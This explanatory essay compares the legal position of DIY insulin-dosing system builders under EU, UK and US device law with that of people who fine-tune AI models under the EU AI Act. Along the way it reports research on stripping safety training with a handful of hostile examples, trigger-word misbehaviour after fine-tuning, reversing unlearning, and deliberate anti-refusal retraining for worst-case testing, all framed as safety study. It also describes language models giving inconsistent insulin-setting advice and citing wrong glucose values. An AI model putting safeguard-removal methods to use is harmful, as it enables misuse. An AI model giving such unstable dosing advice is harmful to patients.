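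A modifier would need to test for both, using harmful requests and everyday questions unrelated to the training. The wording of the tests also matters, because the insecure-code models misbehaved more often when the researchers asked for answers in a code format. In some experiments, fine-tuned models misbehaved only if a particular word appeared in the request, so an ordinary test would miss the problem. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren and trusts the original developer's safety work. On this evidence, the company would have to repeat much of that work.

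### Safeguards that last longer

People can also remove safeguards deliberately, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones. Developers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive further training, whether careless or hostile. One approach, "unlearning", tries to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

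A likely reason is that the model still has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and others, who concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. If safety training is such a wrapper, a little more training can remove it. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried never teaching the model the dangerous material.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program flagged documents by searching for terms on a list, and in one version a small AI classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in the last. Filtering with the classifier took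 less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models scored far lower than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice tests of the subject and about as well on everything else the researchers measured. Training on WikiText didn't restore the knowledge. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about it. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, so this was more than a tenfold improvement.

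Filtering is more like leaving insulin out of the pump than capping the dose. No command can deliver what the reservoir doesn't contain, but someone can refill it. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by giving filtered models 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a research paper that contained the answer. The models did well because they could use the information supplied. This situation isn't unusual, since many current AI systems can search the web. The researchers point out, though, that when a search would find the information, a person could do that search without the model. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use supplied information, but no defence they tested held up against every combination of methods.

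Filtering also does little for the safeguards that ordinary modifiers are most likely to damage. It can keep out specialised knowledge, which appears in relatively few documents, but it doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because neither requires precise knowledge. A modifier of a filtered model can't easily restore dangerous biological knowledge by accident, but can still weaken the model's refusals. Modifiers also can't add filtering later, because that requires training the model again from the beginning.

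The evidence from a commercial model is less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been halved. Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering, and add that developers publish too little detail for precise comparisons. The result looks more like a failure of halving, because a fact that appears in ten documents probably still appears in five after the cut. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant documents.

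Their own result is also limited, because the models were small by current standards, had no training as chatbots and faced only multiple-choice tests. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't a large amount of training in absolute terms, and expect good training material to be the greater obstacle for an attacker. Even so, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) describes careful selection of training data as currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to this research agenda.

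### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't prevent later changes can still try to find out how bad the results could be. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an expert adversary who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

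Testing only the released version of a model isn't enough. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The researchers compared the retrained models mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about level on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never beat o3, and none of the models completed any simulated network attack without hints. Compared with other open-weight models, the retrained version was generally level or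 slightly ahead in biology. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the existing risk, and released it.

The company was testing its own product, but it was fairly open about the study's possible flaws. The training datasets were small and the tools simple, so a determined adversary might have achieved more. The team also didn't retrain the competing open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, could eventually create a serious danger.

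The conclusion applies to gpt-oss in 2025 and can't be carried over to later models. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones in the Singapore Consensus, and reported that AI had overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse. They list pre-release testing for deliberate retraining as a research priority, so they evidently don't consider such testing solved or routine.

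Some developers now endorse worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning before an open-weight release. Tse and colleagues call these tests necessary in a framework they wrote for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, together with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The framework also describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners examined the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The framework doesn't say whether those evaluations included hostile fine-tuning. Its recommendations to developers are voluntary.

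OpenAPS could calculate the worst case for its dosing program from the rate cap and the user's sensitivity to insulin. A model developer can report only the worst result its own testers produced, and as O'Brien and colleagues note, someone else may produce a worse one. The tests also measure how much dangerous ability a skilled adversary could get out of the model, not whether the version made by the company with the school tutor still refuses the requests it should.

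## When a self-builder becomes a manufacturer in law

AAPS publishes its source code but leaves each user to compile the app, and much of its legal position depends on that step. Nobody seriously disputes that the app is a medical device, since it doses insulin and its documentation says so. The argument that protects its developers and users is that nobody supplies the device to anyone else. *Bolt AI into your loop*, a 2026 post on the diabetes technology blog Diabettech, argues that source code can't be used as a device until someone compiles it. On this argument, the person who compiles it manufactures a device, but for their own use, and device law exists to govern people who make devices for others. The post concludes that nobody is supplied and that no compiled program or money changes hands.

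### Self-use under the EU Medical Device Regulation

The EU Medical Device Regulation mostly supports this argument. Article 2(30) defines a manufacturer as a person who makes a device, or has one made, and "markets that device under its name or trademark". A self-builder makes a device but doesn't market it. Under Article 5, a device has to comply with the Regulation when someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Both terms involve making the device available, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Someone who installs an app on their own phone hasn't supplied it to anyone.

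The volunteer projects run a greater risk than their users of being treated as manufacturers. People know AAPS, Loop and Trio by name, so a project might meet the definition of a manufacturer if published code counted as a device.

The Regulation treats devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house as put into service, but exempts them from most requirements if the hospital meets certain conditions, such as showing that no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs. Individuals have no similar provision and probably don't need one, because lawmakers had to write a special rule to bring even hospital-made devices under the Regulation. Still, it is odd that a hospital with a quality management system has to justify its device in writing when a parent who builds one at home doesn't.

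Article 16(1) is harder to avoid. It places a manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance (Article 16(1)(c)). Neither clause mentions supply. On a literal reading, a self-builder who connects an approved pump to an unapproved dosing program for a single patient would need a risk management system, a clinical evaluation, technical documentation and a procedure for reporting incidents.

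AAPS tells self-builders to use only unmodified pumps, so they could reasonably argue that the pump is exactly as the manufacturer sold it and only its commands come from a new source. A regulator might not accept this. The University of Birmingham's *Prescribing and DIY Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes the software as modifying the way the pump delivers insulin.

Article 16 also exempts a person who assembles or adapts a marketed device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. A self-builder fits this description well, apart from the condition about purpose. The intended purpose is whatever the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions or in its advertising. A DIY system doesn't change a pump's purpose if that is stated as delivering insulin, but it arguably does if the instructions restrict the pump to particular controllers. *Open source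 automated insulin delivery* (Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) summarises a legal opinion that the German Diabetes Association commissioned in 2018, before the current Regulation applied. The opinion concluded that assembling a DIY system violates the intended purpose of the devices but isn't a criminal offence.

Article 16's position in the Regulation also helps self-builders. It is in a chapter on supplying devices and the duties of businesses in the supply chain, which suggests that the drafters had resellers and importers in mind. The self-use argument therefore probably still holds under Article 16, but only on a favourable reading, and no court seems to have confirmed it.

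### UK and US law

The British lawyers Roberts, Moore and Quigley (2021), in *Prescribing unapproved medical devices*, give a different reason why DIY systems escape device law. They write that the servers holding the software are outside the EU, so neither the UK rules nor the newer EU Regulation covers it. They cite a personal communication from an official at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator. This defence is fragile because it depends on where the servers are. It also looks doubtful under Article 6 of the EU Regulation, which requires devices offered online to people in the EU to comply, so hosting the code abroad wouldn't be enough to avoid the Regulation if the code is a device.

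Uncompiled code may well be a medical device in the UK. Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, report MHRA guidance that open-source and uncompiled software falls within the rules if it comes with all the installation information. The DIY projects provide that information in great detail. In the UK, this undercuts Diabettech's claim that source code isn't a device. It weakens the legal position of people who publish the code more than that of self-builders, who still supply nobody. But Dickson and colleagues find it unclear when a volunteer who uploads code would count as its manufacturer, because so many people write and maintain it.

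In the US, the duty to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before marketing a device concerns commercial distribution, so a person who builds one system and wears it seems not to have this duty. *Tired of regulatory delays, hacker patients build their own diabetes tech*, by Comstock, reports that Courtney Lias, who directed the FDA division responsible for these devices, made a similar distinction on a conference panel in the movement's early years. She said that patients like those on the panel understood what they were doing and the risks they might be taking, but that telling other people online how to do it was "different" because those people hadn't designed the system and didn't know its limitations.

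The panel remark, though not a ruling, is less favourable to the DIY projects than Diabettech's argument, which treats published instructions as harmless. Dana Lewis, on the same panel, agreed with the FDA that publishing all the code would be wrong, because users need to know "the 20 ways it's going to break". OpenAPS's dosing code has since become public. According to Roberts and colleagues, the FDA later warned patients and health professionals against unauthorised systems after a report that a DIY user had received too much insulin. Self-use therefore looks fairly safe legally in the US, but the position of people who publish code and instructions is uncertain.

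### Class IIa, IIb or III

Anyone who supplies a dosing program needs to know its risk class, because devices in higher classes face stricter checks before sale. The EU classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III, and sources disagree about which one dosing programs belong in.

Diabettech applies Rule 11, which covers software that informs treatment decisions, and arrives at Class IIa, or IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health. But Rule 11 puts software in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration, and severe low glucose can kill. Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop*, therefore consider Class III the likely result under Rule 11.

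Rule 22 leads to Class III more directly. It covers powered treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment, and names closed-loop systems as an example. An unofficial copy of the EU's classification guidance, *practical issues and examples*, lists automated closed-loop insulin delivery under this rule. QbD Group dates the latest revision of the guidance to 20 April 2026, and RAPS's *MDCG updates guidance on device classification, EMDN and supply disruptions* reports no significant change to the rules in it. Where two rules give different classes, the higher one applies, so a dosing program in the EU is Class III. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* gives the example of melanoma-detection software, which is Class III under Rule 11 even though the scanner it controls is only Class IIa.

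The confusion is understandable because two approved systems, Diabeloop and CamAPS FX, are in Class IIb. However, they were approved in 2018 and 2020 under an older directive, and a transitional rule lets such devices stay on the market until the end of 2028. Great Britain still uses classification rules derived from that directive, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU Regulation. The US has its own three-class scale.

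| Jurisdiction | Basis | Class of a dosing program |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Northern Ireland | Rules 11 and 22 of the current Regulation | III (highest of four) |
| Great Britain | Rule 9 of the older directive | IIb (second highest of four) |
| US | Equivalence to a controller the FDA had already authorised | II (middle of three) |

The US entry comes from Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop that the FDA cleared in January 2023. The classes don't affect self-builders as long as the self-use argument holds, but they show how much work a volunteer would have to do if they started supplying the system to others. In the EU, the volunteer would need the same assessment that a company needs for its highest-risk products.

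### Acts that may cross the line

The table applies the EU definitions to what people in the DIY community do. The assessments are inferences from the text of the Regulation, and a national court could disagree with any of them.

| Act | Likely position in the EU | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing instructions | Not supply of a device | Code and full instructions together may amount to a device |
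| Sharing source code | Probably not supply | The UK regulator's guidance covers uncompiled software |
| Building for one's own child | Probably self-use | The Regulation has no rule for families, and the child is another person |
| Building for a friend | Risky | A favour may not be a commercial activity |
| Handing out a compiled app | Probably supply, especially to a large group | Whether unpaid volunteers carry on a commercial activity |
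| Running a hosted service | Must comply if commercial, even if nobody downloads anything | The same doubt about volunteers |

Diabettech argues that anyone who builds all or part of a system for somebody else becomes a manufacturer, even if they charge nothing. That goes further than the Regulation, which covers free supply only when it happens in the course of a commercial activity. A person who sets up a friend's phone isn't obviously engaged in commercial activity. A group that sends regular releases to hundreds of people under its own brand would find it harder to argue that it isn't.

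The German opinion was much stricter about building for friends. It concluded that a person who builds a system and passes it on to another patient can be prosecuted under Germany's Medical Devices Act and is also liable for the system under product liability law. Even a doctor or nurse who put patients in touch with expert users might be prosecuted for placing an unapproved device on the market. The opinion predates the current Regulation and applies only in Germany, but anyone planning to build for friends there should take it seriously.

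The community's customs seem to reflect a worry that helping someone build a system could make the helper its manufacturer in law. At build workshops, experienced users advise newcomers but don't physically help them, according to the University of Birmingham. The newcomer remains the builder, but it is unclear how much this would matter in court if the helper dictated every step.

With a compiled app, the supplier can no longer say that each user made their own. Some developers could distribute copies through TestFlight, Apple's system for test versions of apps. Diabettech points out that keeping to a small internal group makes matters worse, because the developer has to add each tester to their own account, so Apple has a list of who received the app. Apple also requires drug dosage calculators to come from an approved type of organisation, such as a drug manufacturer, hospital, university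 or pharmacy, or to have a regulator's approval. Because this is a company's rule, breaking it can't make anyone a manufacturer in law, but Apple could remove the app.

Parents are in a better legal position than friends. A parent who builds for a child is hardly engaged in commercial activity, and the exemption for adapting a device for an individual patient seems to fit parents as well as it fits an adult self-builder. But Oliver and colleagues' summary of the German opinion doesn't mention parents, and the ban on passing a system to "other patients" has no stated exception for them.

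### Language models in dosing apps

Over the last year or so, developers have begun to add language models to dosing apps descended from OpenAPS. The models estimate carbohydrate from photographs of meals or suggest changes to settings. According to Diabettech, suggesting settings is the more dangerous use. A wrong carbohydrate estimate leads to one wrong bolus. The app caps the size of that bolus, and the user is awake and looking at the food. A wrong sensitivity factor affects every later correction, including those made while the user is asleep.

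Diabettech has tested both uses. In one test, models received the same photograph 500 times, with randomness turned right down. Estimates for a plate of paella ranged from 55 to 484 grams of carbohydrate. For someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams, the dose would be anywhere from 5.5 to 48.4 units. Three models consistently estimated 28 grams for a cheese sandwich that contained 40, although the correct figure was on the packet in the photograph.

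In another test, five models received a week of glucose and pump data and recommended settings for three people. All five recommended setting the duration of insulin activity to four or five hours for people whose settings were nine or ten. A shorter duration makes the program stop counting old insulin sooner, so it may add more on top. Nine in ten recommendations were closer to the model's average for all three people than to the person's own settings. About a third of the glucose values the models cited as evidence were wrong.

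Diabettech recommended giving models the user's current settings and checking the values they cite. In August 2026 a paid Android app did both. It packaged the user's data with prompts for a chatbot, then checked the chatbot's reply before displaying it as a settings review. Diabettech's author ran this process 490 times with 11 models, always on the same personal record. The models now quoted the data accurately, but their conclusions still varied:

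- One model lowered the limit on insulin on board in 49 of 50 conversations, but proposed 18 different pairs of values.
- Four models changed nothing.
- One model proposed 14 different sensitivity factors, from 30 to 180, when the current setting was 56.

When glucose is 56 mg/dL above target, the current setting gives a correction of 1 unit. A factor of 30 would give 1.9 units, and a factor of 180 would give 0.3. Someone who ran the review once would have seen only one answer, marked as checked. The developer withdrew the app and refunded its subscribers after Diabettech published the results. One person's record can't show how often such advice would harm people, but it does show that the same data can produce very different advice.

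Nobody can check a language model by reading it, the way programmers check dosing code, so a project that adds a model has to learn how it behaves from its answers. How much the project can learn depends on whether users paste their data into a chatbot, enter their own API key (a code that lets the app use a model through their account) or use a service that the project hosts.

| | Pasted data | User's own key | Hosted service |
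|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the data to the model | The user | The app, through the user's account | The project's service |
| Project can control the question and check the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Project can keep everyone on one model version | No | No, the user picks the model | Yes |
| Project can see what users were told | No | No | Yes |
| Diabettech's view of the law | Self-use | Self-use | Supply of a device |

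The model makes the same mistakes in all three arrangements. Pasting at least forces the user to retype every number, which gives them a chance to notice something strange. An app that uses the user's key can query the model five times and show the spread, check cited glucose values against the real record, and prevent the model from changing the maximum doses, but the project's developers never see what advice people received. A hosted service exposes all its users to a bad version at once, but it can record each suggestion and what the user did with it, and return to an earlier version within an hour.

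Diabettech's legal view needs some adjustment. The paid Android app relied on pasted data, yet its developer sold a finished product, so pasting alone doesn't keep a developer outside device regulation. The self-use argument works only if the prompts come as part of source code that users compile themselves, and the MHRA's guidance on uncompiled software makes even that uncertain in Britain. For hosted services, Article 6(2) of the EU Regulation supports Diabettech's conclusion. It covers devices that someone uses in a commercial context to provide diagnosis or treatment online, even if nobody places them on the market. A volunteer service could still argue that it isn't commercial. Using AI wouldn't exempt it, since EU guidance expressly includes medical AI software in device law, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes. A service that only advised on settings would fall under Rule 11, probably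 in Class IIb or III, because a wrong setting can cause severe low glucose.

A careful developer has to see the advice to find out whether it is safe, and only the hosted service allows that. Collecting and reviewing records of the advice is post-market surveillance, one of a manufacturer's duties. But hosting the service makes the developer a manufacturer, who is also legally responsible for a database of users' glucose readings, insulin doses and settings. A developer who avoids these duties by choosing one of the other arrangements never learns what users were told. Diabettech admits to having found no solution.

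Voluntary data donation may be a partial solution. Some OpenAPS users already donate their data, according to Oliver and colleagues, and an app that uses the customer's own key could invite people to donate the model's answers too. Whoever received the data would have to protect it, but wouldn't be supplying the advice. But volunteers may not be typical users, and someone who has just had a severe low may not send a report.

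Developers can also test before release; Diabettech's 490 runs cost about £150. Or they can use the model for a safer task, such as explaining why the program changed a dose overnight. The dosing code already records the reasons for its dose changes, so the app could check the explanation against them, and the model would be unable to affect the insulin.

### Who could be liable for harm

A person can owe compensation without being a manufacturer under device law. In the UK, most of these questions fall under negligence, which requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it and harm caused by that failure. As of 2021, Dickson and colleagues knew of no court case that settled how negligence law applies to DIY insulin systems, so their conclusions are predictions based on cases about other subjects.

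**Programmers** would be difficult to sue successfully. No court had decided whether they owe users a duty of care, and many volunteers in different countries contribute to each program, so it is hard to link an injury to a particular person. Manufacturers can also be liable for defective products without proof of negligence, under rules that come from the EU Product Liability Directive. But Dickson, in *Do-It-Yourself Diabetes Technology and the Law*, points out that the law often treats software as a service instead of a product. The University of Birmingham also raises, but does not answer, the question of whether workshop helpers, or sites such as GitHub that host the code, could be liable.

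Pump manufacturers are easier to identify and have more money, but they would argue that the user had used the pump in a way they never intended. Some manufacturers knowingly leave their pumps' communications open to outside software, and a court might consider such a pump defective. Dickson and colleagues think the usual warnings against unapproved use could be a sufficient defense. The German opinion was more definite and found that manufacturers are not liable for devices used in this way.

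UK law doesn't forbid parents to use a DIY system for a child who can't consent, but if a dispute reached court, the child's welfare would come first. The parents would have to show that they expected the system to do at least as well as an approved one. This was easier to show in 2021, when the UK had only four approved systems and the health service didn't offer all of them everywhere. As approved systems become easier to get, parents will probably need a more specific reason, such as a feature that their child needs and no approved system offers.

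Prescribers have more case law to guide them, and the components they prescribe are all authorised products. Dickson and colleagues think a doctor is unlikely to be negligent for failing to mention DIY systems, or for discussing them with a patient who understands the material risks. A doctor who gave wrong technical advice could be liable if the patient relied on it and came to harm, so doctors should admit what they don't know. Courts would judge prescriptions for the components against accepted medical practice. Refusing supplies to an existing pump user because they plan to build a DIY system could be negligent if harm followed. A doctor is very unlikely to be liable if the patient conceals the system.

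German doctors received more restrictive advice. Under the 2018 opinion, they should explain the dangers, document the conversation and clearly distance themselves from the system. A professional who trained patients to use such a system could become its "operator" in law. A British doctor who followed this advice might give patients less help than UK law allows.

Disclaimers offer the volunteers some protection. Open-source licences usually deny liability and warranty, as *Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)* notes, and OpenAPS asks users to "release any contributors from liability" and to assume full responsibility. The University of Birmingham doubts that people can escape liability so easily under UK law. A clear warning could still help a programmer argue that the software wasn't defective. It could also show that an adult user knew and accepted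 the risk, and the weeks of work needed to set up a system support the same conclusion.

But a disclaimer doesn't change who counts as a manufacturer, because the EU definitions depend on what someone supplies and for what purpose, and users can't waive them. It is also weakest in the cases where a court might have most sympathy with the claimant, such as that of a six-year-old whose parent clicked through the warnings, since the child hasn't accepted any risk.

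## When a fine-tuner becomes the developer in law

A self-builder stays outside most of EU device law by never supplying the finished insulin system to anyone else. People who fine-tune AI models often can't make that argument, because many of them upload the new weights to a model hub for anyone to use. That is closer to handing out a compiled app than to sharing source code. Whether the law treats them as the developer depends largely on how much they changed the model, which the European Commission measures mainly by the amount of computing used.

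### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, on the provider. The provider is whoever develops or commissions a model and places it on the market under their own name. As in device law, a free release counts as placing a model on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission gives a first upload to a public hub as an example, and it regards the uploader, not the hub, as the provider.

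The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) supply a test. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations).

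As an indication that a change is significant, the European Commission (2025) uses one third of the computing that went into training the original model. A modifier who uses more than that probably becomes a provider. Modifiers often don't know the original figure, so the Commission also gives fixed figures for those who can't reasonably know or estimate it. For many language models, an approximate formula is enough:

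operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The table applies the formula to a model with 100 billion parameters, or weights. The first row assumes that the model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

| What the modifier knows about the original | Threshold (operations) | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 9 × 10^24 operations | 3 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Training unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 (a third of 10^25) | 5.6 trillion |
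| Training unknown, any other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) | 56 billion |

The 10^23 in the last row is the Commission's rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose. The fallback figures are usually stricter than the real ones, so a modifier has good reason to find out the original figure if they can.

A modifier who becomes the developer in law has fewer duties than the original developer. The technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary of training data have to cover only the new data. A modifier outside the EU also needs a representative there. Modifiers who release the model under a free licence, publish the weights and basic information about it, and don't make money from it are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements. A licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't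 qualify for this exemption.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission does not exempt open-source releases from these duties.

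The one-third rule seems unchanged so far. The European Commission's help desk for the Act still gave it in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but these do not seem to refer to a new version, because the Commission's own page gives July 2025 and the law firm describes the same 10^23 threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026. If the review raised the 10^25 figure, the fallback threshold for modifiers would rise with it.

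Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that this leaves unclear what a person who modifies one of those older models should do in the meantime.

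### What ordinary fine-tuning adds up to

Suppose a company fine-tunes the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, a fair amount of text for a specialised task. By the formula, this takes 6 × 100 billion × 10 million, or 6 × 10^18, operations. One third of 10^25 is roughly 550,000 times as much, and even the lower fallback is more than 5,000 times as much.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed in use. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's A100, the company's job amounts to about 11 hours of work for one chip, although several chips would have to share it because the model doesn't fit on one. One A100 would need about 700 years to reach one third of 10^25.

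If the modifier trains as many parameters as the original developer did, the parameter count cancels out and the threshold is one third of the original token count. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the longest attempt to restore filtered knowledge used 300 million tokens, against 550 billion in the original training, and would have needed about 600 times as many to reach one third. By the formula, the original training took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, too few for the Commission to presume that the models were general-purpose.

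The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It also doesn't explain how the criterion applies to some common practices, such as merging. When models are merged, the Commission counts the computing used to train each of them towards the total for the result. On a literal reading, a hobbyist who merged two models of 6 × 10^24 operations each would have a model above 10^25, even though merging takes hardly any computing. It is unclear whether that would also make the hobbyist the model's provider.

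The guidelines also don't specify whether a series of small changes by one modifier adds up over time, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The law firm advises companies to keep a running total. The problem is worse when the changes come from different people. In a five-generation family tree like the one Laufer and colleagues found for an IBM model, every modifier might stay far below the one-third threshold while the last model behaves very differently from the first.

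### Small changes that weaken safeguards

Removing a model's refusals can take much less computing than the company's fine-tuning job. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites Qi and colleagues, who compromised a model's safety training with ten hostile examples for under $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If each example were 1,000 tokens long and training went through them ten times, the total would be 100,000 tokens. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that would take 6 × 10^16 operations, about 55 million times less than one third of 10^25. Gomes concludes that the most dangerous modifications fall below the line of "regulatory visibility".

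This is correct about the computing threshold, but the threshold is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model, including its systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a model that can help with biological weapons arguably changes its systemic risk a great deal. Endal and colleagues cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who count fine-tuning and jailbreaking through changed parameters as substantial modifications, however much computing they use.

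A regulator would have trouble relying on that argument. Systemic risk is by definition limited to the most capable models, so it can't cover the smaller ones that most hobbyists modify. The Commission also holds that developers can't take a model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because the model presents the risk with or without them. A defence lawyer for someone who modified a model would use this to claim that removing the safeguards left the risk unchanged. That claim seems weak, since the Commission does expect safeguards to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

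The Commission's FAQ is less precise than the guidelines. It says that those who modify a model become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. For now, a person who publishes an "uncensored" copy of an open-weight model probably faces little risk under the Act's rules on models.

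The guidelines don't directly specify who is responsible for the modified copy. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. Yet the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything. Orrick suggests that the provider use its contracts to require reports of changes, reserve a right to audit, and limit what customers may modify.

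These contracts make sense for a company that knows its customers. A developer that has released weights publicly doesn't know who has modified them, and Alibaba could hardly process reports on more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives. Restricting modification could also disqualify the developer from the open-source exemption, although the Commission accepts proportionate terms that protect public safety. The developer of an open-weight model may remain responsible for a version it has never seen, while an insulin pump maker at least knows which pumps it sold.

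### When the model is part of a system

A model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds an interface or other software that lets people use it. The Act has separate rules for systems, and these depend mostly on what the system is for. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone takes over as provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, substantially modify it and it remains high-risk, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation has a similar list. Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial, regardless of the number of operations, if the original provider's assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

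The company that fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor schoolchildren could fall under one set of rules and not the other. Its fine-tuning would be far below the one-third threshold. If the tutor only explains fractions, the system probably isn't high-risk either. But the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate what students have learned, even when the results are used to steer the teaching. A company that turned a general chatbot into this kind of tutor would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it did no fine-tuning. It would need a risk management system, suitable training data, logs, human oversight and an assessment before release.

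A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Mayer Brown also describes draft Commission guidance from May 2026, under which a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude them. This could affect modifiers who describe their work as good for everything.

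Using a system without supplying it to others is less of a defence under the AI Act than under device law. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supply for one's own use, so a company that builds a hiring tool for its own staff can be a provider without selling it. The Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market, at least when that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

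Article 2(10) exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of deployers, the Act's term for users. It doesn't mention providers, so on a literal reading, someone who builds a high-risk system for their own use at home could still be its provider. This will rarely matter, because most uses on the high-risk list are things that employers, schools and public authorities do to other people.

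A home-built dosing app that contains AI is a possible exception. The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. A self-builder outside device law doesn't need that assessment, so the Act's high-risk rules shouldn't apply either. If a court rejected the self-use argument, both laws could apply.

### Compensation for a defective model

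The AI Act lets authorities fine providers, but the fines don't go to anyone the model has injured. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers compensation. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive makes clear that software is a product, which had been in doubt, and its preamble lists providers of AI systems as manufacturers. As under the previous directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

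A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. A court would probably not borrow the one-third figure, which comes from non-binding guidance on a different law, so fine-tuning a model on ten examples that remove its refusals could count as a substantial modification.

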